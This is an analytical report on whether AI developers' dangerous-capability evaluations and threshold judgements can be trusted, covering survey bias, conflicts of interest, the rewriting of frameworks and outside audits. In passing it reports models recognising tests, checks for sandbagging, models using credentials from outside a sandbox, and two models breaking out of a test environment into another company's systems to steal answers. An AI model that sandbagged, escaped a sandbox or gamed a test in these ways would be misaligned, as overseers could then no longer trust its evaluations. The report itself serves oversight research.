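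METR now calls this method unreliable, which weakens one of the best checks on people's impressions just as developers have come to depend on them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). Some of that spread may be real, because people do different jobs. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to be sceptical of the size of that effect too.

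The programmers' impressions still have some value. In TFD's analysis, the speed-up was 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, twice the overall figure. People may be better at telling where AI helps than how much it helps. If so, a developer could use a survey to choose which tasks to test next, but a regulator shouldn't use one to set a threshold.

The programmers in the first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, whereas METR worried that Anthropic's survey would make the model look weaker than it was. Because measurements can err in either direction, a regulator can't correct for the errors by adding a fixed margin to every result.

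### Models that recognise a test

METR reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. This is most damaging for tests of how a model tends to behave. It affects a capability evaluation only if the model does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for deliberate underperformance. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of several versions of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a researcher followed up on the suspicious ones. The check could catch a model that openly reasons about holding back, but would be much less likely to catch one that makes plausible mistakes. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish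 tests from real use even when its output didn't mention this.

Models seem increasingly likely to suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the model became better behaved or suspected a trap more often.

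Researchers disagree about how serious a problem sandbagging already is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dan Selsam of OpenAI warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal. If Mallen is right, systematic sandbagging is more of a worry for future models than an explanation of today's scores.

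### From test tasks to real harm

A model may perform differently on real work than on a test, even if the test is well made and the model performs as well as it can. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

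Kasirzadeh argued that testing models one at a time would miss some ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as something directly caused by a single AI model, but an attacker could combine several models that are each below the threshold, or a model could contribute indirectly through a long chain of events. Kasirzadeh also found no rigorous justification for the policy's numerical thresholds, and argued that developers should be accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

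The best evidence on how well test scores predict real-world performance comes from biology. Models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined whether that knowledge would help beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the results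 didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded in all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

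The models may still have given modest help on such tasks, though a very large effect looks unlikely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval around the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

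One plausible reason the models did so much better on written tests is that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure conveys more than reading about it. If novices' difficulties explain the gap, written tests exaggerate the danger from novices. Another plausible reason is that the participants used the models badly: 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. In that case, the trial understates what better-prepared novices could do.

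Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and results from mid-2025 cannot show whether a model from late 2026 has crossed a threshold.

#### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns whether a model could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons.

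In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had already described the CB-2 judgement in June as much less clear than for previous models, and the company again expressed some uncertainty in September when it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2.

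Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams of experts spent up to 16 hours on a difficult problem with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

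The time saved had grown by almost 80% since Opus 5.5, but the low feasibility scores suggest that teams were working faster without producing workable plans. Both figures are experts' estimates, so they have some of the same uncertainty as a staff survey.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably belongs below CB-2, but he doubts this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In the 100-task example, the regulator had set the threshold at 50, so a tester could calculate how far a score of 45 fell below it. Anthropic has given no such figure for CB-2, so nobody can calculate how close Mythos 5.2 came to it.

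## How can a developer's interests affect the result?

When a threshold leaves as much to judgement as CB-2 does, a developer's interests can affect the result without anyone making a false statement. The developer chooses the test, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, when to stop testing and which results to publish. If it also wrote the threshold, it decides how to interpret the wording and when to change it. People who hope for a particular result can make each of these choices in good faith and still consistently favour that result.

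### Reasons to understate and to overstate

GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy before February 2026 gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

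*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it a structural conflict of interest that the company racing to release a system also decides whether it is too risky to release. The paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

Developers may now have another reason not to report strong cyber abilities, because the US government may respond by restricting access to their models. In June 2026 it barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. In June it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration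 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch.

But developers also sell their models on ability. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read the documents released with a model as advertising to customers and investors. It raises the possibility that Anthropic was trying to build excitement before selling shares to the public when it published its claims about Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model. The writer Rob Wiblin, whom the post criticises, had called withholding the model costly for Anthropic. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone had verified them.

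A claim can be good advertising and still be true. METR's test before release, for example, supported the view that Mythos Preview was very capable. The incentive to advertise may affect which details reach the public more than it affects whether the claims are true. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model attacked the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, in a setup without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. Anthropic stated this in a document that flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* quotes, but someone who heard only that the model had beaten Firefox would have overestimated what the test showed.

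A developer could also exaggerate danger to win rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Anthropic had openly hoped to use evidence from its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but Anthropic (2026) wrote that this mostly didn't work because the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case. This shows how such a motive could affect results, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic inflated one. A company set on exaggerating would be unlikely to admit that its case was weak, although the admission also helped Anthropic justify looser commitments.

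### Choosing a test and deciding how hard to try

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, it cited the model's results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for Epoch AI to build the benchmark, and the two had agreed to keep the arrangement secret until the announcement. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Such training can raise a score without making a model much better at mathematics. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but the secrecy kept mathematicians and customers from asking about the conflict of interest.

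Developers can also guard against this kind of error. In 2026 OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built another version of the test with 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

How much effort a developer puts into elicitation may depend on the consequences of a high score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, which measures reasoning. They have no commercial reason to spend as much on a test where a high score brings extra duties. A developer could give its model a huge budget for a reasoning test and a small one for a test of weapons-related capabilities, and describe both budgets accurately.

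OpenAI's safety framework partly accounts for this problem by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). But an outsider still needs to know how much effort went into a particular test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably. Many gave some basic information about elicitation, but readers might need more detail to tell whether the results came close to the model's true ability.

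Sometimes the published details show a developer making choices that go against its interests. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a single success as a solution. The company also counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved through unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Both choices raised the score on a test where the company would have preferred a low one.

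#### When to stop testing

A developer under pressure to launch may stop testing too soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That could be true, since an automated test can check more in a day than a person can. But outsiders can infer little about a review's quality from its length unless they also know what testers dropped.

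Repeating tests can also introduce bias if the developer rechecks only the results it dislikes. In a hypothetical case, a model is so close to a threshold that half of all test runs would put it above. If the developer repeats the test once whenever the first result is above the threshold, and keeps the second result, the chance that it reports the model as above the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, even though each run was fair. The chance would stay at 50% if the developer repeated the test regardless of the first result.

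Anthropic followed up in this one-sided way with the five staff members whose survey answers implied more risk. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. The later conclusion may well be right, but to judge it, a regulator would want to know whether the company rechecks models just as closely when they seem safe at first.

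### Publishing the best scores

Developers test many versions of a model before releasing one, so they can often choose which scores outsiders see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers. A handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and retract scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

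Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score is genuine. If 27 versions are equally good and random error moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. His remarks are stronger evidence than the incentive alone, because he held a senior position at the company.

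It is harder to tell how common this is. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on some benchmarks than the models' developers did. Selective reporting could explain the gap, but so could weaker elicitation by the outside researchers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked whether developers' interests distort benchmark results in general. It estimated models' abilities once from benchmarks on which a leading developer had published its own model's score, and again from benchmarks on which none had. If developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they publish, or reported only flattering scores, the models should have looked stronger on the first group. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this. This is some evidence against a large distortion across the industry, although averaging could hide one company's behaviour.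 Developers mostly want to do well on these benchmarks, so the result is little evidence about tests that could bring them extra duties.

### Reading a vague threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The company's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. The accusation mattered legally because a new California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

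OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report.

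OpenAI gave this interpretation when it had a finished model to release, and the interpretation allowed the release. It may also be what OpenAI had meant all along. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the original wording ambiguous. If OpenAI had published the same clarification a year earlier, critics would have had much less reason to suspect it.

A second dispute followed in July. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Several safety experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level above High. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

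Nolan's July 2026 article in Fortune describes how the definition of Critical left room for argument. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading, but accepted that the flaws they used might not have covered every level of severity. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. In September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not given that designation to either model from the July incident.

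### Rewriting the threshold

Google DeepMind changed its cyber threshold in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Under the February 2025 version, a model crossed the threshold if its help could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Under the September version, the model's help must be enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

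Google DeepMind had also prepared a harder set of 13 challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none in the new set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that it may have crossed the old threshold. They add that outsiders cannot tell a real improvement in safety from a reclassification when the company controls the definitions and the tests.

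Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind made the change to single out the threats that need the strictest measures. The company also said that the old challenges would soon be too easy, and replacing a nearly saturated test is good practice. The published results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold, because the old challenges tested individual steps of an attack, and solving 11 of them doesn't establish a tenfold fall in the cost of a whole attack. The score did set off an early warning, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done under the old rules, and the company kept its cyber safeguards in place.

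The change for CBRN weapons is harder to assess. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the early warning under the old framework. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on one set of biology questions and about as well on another, yet it did not set off the revised warning. Google DeepMind says the new framework is better calibrated to real harm. This is plausible, since the trial by Hong and colleagues showed that written tests can be poor predictors of success in a laboratory. Google DeepMind also kept precautions in place here. But it published its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro only under the new framework. If it had also published one under the old framework, readers could have separated the effect of the new model from the effect of the new framework.

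In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new framework an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic changed both its thresholds and their consequences. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It also removed the threshold that the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was about, for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is for a much larger effect, compressing two years of AI progress into one.

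Commercial pressure was part of Anthropic's stated reason for easing its safety restrictions. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, less responsible developers could take the lead. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments. GovAI's reviewers also reacted badly at first, but came to think that openness about the constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

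Karnofsky expects the change to make Anthropic's risk assessments more honest, because the company no longer imposes such a heavy burden on itself when it admits to a dangerous capability. If he is right, the threshold provides better information but restrains Anthropic less. A regulator faces the same trade-off, because the more burdensome its requirements are, the more a developer gains from a finding that they don't apply.

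Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The company is therefore revising its rules just as they start to constrain it, although a framework that mostly dates from 2023 probably does need revision, and OpenAI was tightening its security at the same time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US policy group ARI, asserts that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The evidence for this is uneven, since Anthropic openly dropped a commitment, but nobody has shown that Google DeepMind's new wording exempted Gemini 3 Pro from any requirement.

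### When would a fine deter understatement?

A law could fine developers that understate what their models can do. As an illustration, suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a developer $300 million in delay. If it considers only money, understating pays when

chance of detection × fine < cost of delay

If the fine is $1 million, understating capability is profitable even if detection is certain, because the fine is far smaller than the $300 million cost of the delay. If the fine is 3% of turnover, a developer with a turnover of $40 billion risks $1.2 billion, so understating stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 25% (300 ÷ 1,200).

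The $300 million is invented, but the turnover is realistic. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). This growth matters if the law bases the fine on past turnover. With a turnover of $13 billion, the fine would be $390 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 77% for the fine to deter the developer. The delay could also cost much more than $300 million, since that is less than three days of revenue at the newer rate. If it cost more than $1.2 billion, a fine of 3% of $40 billion would not deter even a developer that was sure to be caught.

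This calculation leaves out several reasons to be honest. A developer caught understating a model's capabilities might face the delay as well as the fine, which would lower the break-even chance of detection from 25% to 20%. It could also lose the trust of customers and governments, and investors might sue over misleading statements. Employees who report wrongdoing make detection more likely, and Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations.

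It also leaves out how hard a breach is to prove. A regulator must prove that the developer broke a rule, and a small elicitation budget or a convenient reading of a vague threshold may not break one. Suppose the regulator notices half of all understatements but can prove a breach in only a tenth of those. The chance of a fine is then 5%, so a $1.2 billion fine costs the developer $60 million on average, a fifth of what it saves by avoiding the delay. Raising the fine does little to deter understatement that the rules allow.

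### Results that developers published against their own interest

Developers can reply that they have published findings that went against their own interests. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

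Developers have also accepted duties on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that the company treated the model as High for cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

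These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that developers always report as little ability as they can, but they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the consequences for it were much worse. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before declaring that any model had reached the levels where Karnofsky had felt the most pressure, so nobody saw whether it would have paused.

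The Astra rating may also have helped OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and gave the Critical rating in the next sentence. For a security company choosing a model, that rating is a reason to pick Astra. Staying silent would also have been risky, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's own account shows that it disclosed its models' part in the breach only the week after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

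A regulator can therefore usually give more weight to a developer's finding that its model has crossed a threshold than to a finding that it hasn't. The difference in weight is smaller when customers and investors treat a rating of "dangerous" as proof of quality.

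## Can outsiders check what a developer reports?

A regulator has most reason to check a developer's finding that a model falls below a threshold. How well outsiders can check it depends on what the developer lets them see. Anyone can read a published report or test a public model. A few organisations can test a model before its release, and very few have examined a developer's internal records or questioned its staff.

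| What the outsider does | Claims it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the published report | Conclusions that don't follow from the stated evidence | False figures, and tests the developer left out |
| Tests the released model | "The model can't do this", if the tester gets it to do it | Abilities that safeguards block, and anything about unreleased models |
| Tests the unreleased model | The same claim, in time to affect the release; also cheating or holding back, if the tester can read the model's reasoning | How staff use the model, and how fast the company's research is moving |
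| Inspects records and interviews staff | Selective reporting, and claims about research speed, computing power or monitoring | Records that the developer withholds or falsifies |

Outsiders can find a weak argument just by reading a developer's report. Any careful reader of Anthropic's February risk report could have made METR's objection that AI might speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. But someone who had only the published summary would probably not have noticed that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer.

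Outside testers can refute a claim that a model is incapable of something more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed an attack in all of 20 attempts. If an outside tester gets the model to succeed once, that shows the model can carry out the attack. If the tester also sees 20 failures, the model's true success rate could still be about 7%, because a model with that rate would fail all 40 attempts about 5% of the time. Better tools might raise the rate further.

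Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and used AI to review its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Because the answers came from OpenAI itself, they could rule out an honest misunderstanding more easily than a deliberate falsehood.

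Later that year, METR compared what a developer wrote privately with what it planned to publish. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report with and without redactions (passages removed at the developer's request), and METR obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. An evaluator with both versions can tell whether the public one gives a false impression.

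### Levels of assurance

The amount of access auditors have is only a rough guide to how much confidence their check deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a separate scale for that confidence, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

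The paper describes AAL-1 as the best existing practice at the time and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors need access to more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

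A regulator that receives an audit today should therefore assume that the auditors can catch mistakes and selective reporting but might not catch a developer determined to deceive them. Most outside assessments don't achieve even that much, because they use only public information and public products.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most in-depth published check of a developer's claims so far is METR's review of the speed of AI research at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it. An outsider with access only to released models could not answer any of these questions well.

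Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, which were set in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a small number of cases.

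According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews instead of testing the unreleased models, and neither requested nor received access to them. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject, collected and analyzed data for the project. Their help probably let METR understand far more in eleven weeks than it could have alone, but it also made METR depend on Anthropic for much of the raw material.

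METR's review went further than AAL-1 describes, because METR studied Anthropic's research as a whole and saw a great deal of non-public data. The review was still far from ruling out deception. If Anthropic had given METR false scores for an unreleased model, METR could have looked for inconsistencies with other records but could not have run the model to check.

#### How fast the models were improving

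METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic would make almost as much progress on the index in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

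Internal access changed this estimate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have explained the data as a single jump around Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

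The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed. That assumption affects the estimate because the index converts each extra success into an amount of progress, and the tasks that newer models solve are mostly the harder ones. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

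The result also depends on the period used for comparison. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look too large. If the company's normal pace were 25% faster than METR measured for those years, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5 (1.9 ÷ 1.25).

METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks whose results a computer or a person can grade, and it may overstate progress on messier work.

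#### How much of it was due to AI

Faster growth in computing power was the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Developers train each generation of models with more computing power than the last, so models would improve even if research methods stayed the same, but this would explain an acceleration only if computing power had grown faster than before. METR had the figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth was not the cause. Outsiders cannot repeat this check because Anthropic treats its compute figures as commercially sensitive.

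METR was much less sure of the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Interviewees gave different explanations. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and had tried far more ideas since AI took over much of that work. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

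If we assume the causes of the acceleration add together, the 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, of which AI would account for about 0.7. Without AI, Anthropic would still have accelerated to nearly 1.2 times its old pace. If the true acceleration were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 0.24. An error in the estimated acceleration therefore causes an error in the estimate of AI's contribution, even if the 80% is right.

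METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

#### What the staff believed

In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much AI increased their productivity. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

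In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the figure is less absurd than it looks. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She notes that progress comes from both better research methods and growth in training compute. If each used to supply half of all progress, and total progress doubles while compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast. They now have to supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5. If methods used to supply two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

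Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

so if experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, making research k times as fast takes k² times as much labour. For a speed-up of two to three, that is four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

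Ten is close to the staff's twelve, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Cotra says substantially more or less than ten is plausible, and Redwood Research had earlier guessed that labour about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. The calculation still shows that staff could feel ten times as productive while the company's progress only doubled. A regulator that read the twelve as the speedup in AI progress would overstate the acceleration about sixfold.

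### What the August risk report left out

METR's access also let it check Anthropic's claim, already published in its August 2026 risk report, that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this claim than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured further gains.

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

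KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's sentence was not false, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which gives the public wording some support. But a reader of the public version could not have known whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and with a threshold at two, 1.97 is much more concerning.

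In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost three months after the risk report, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

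### The redactions

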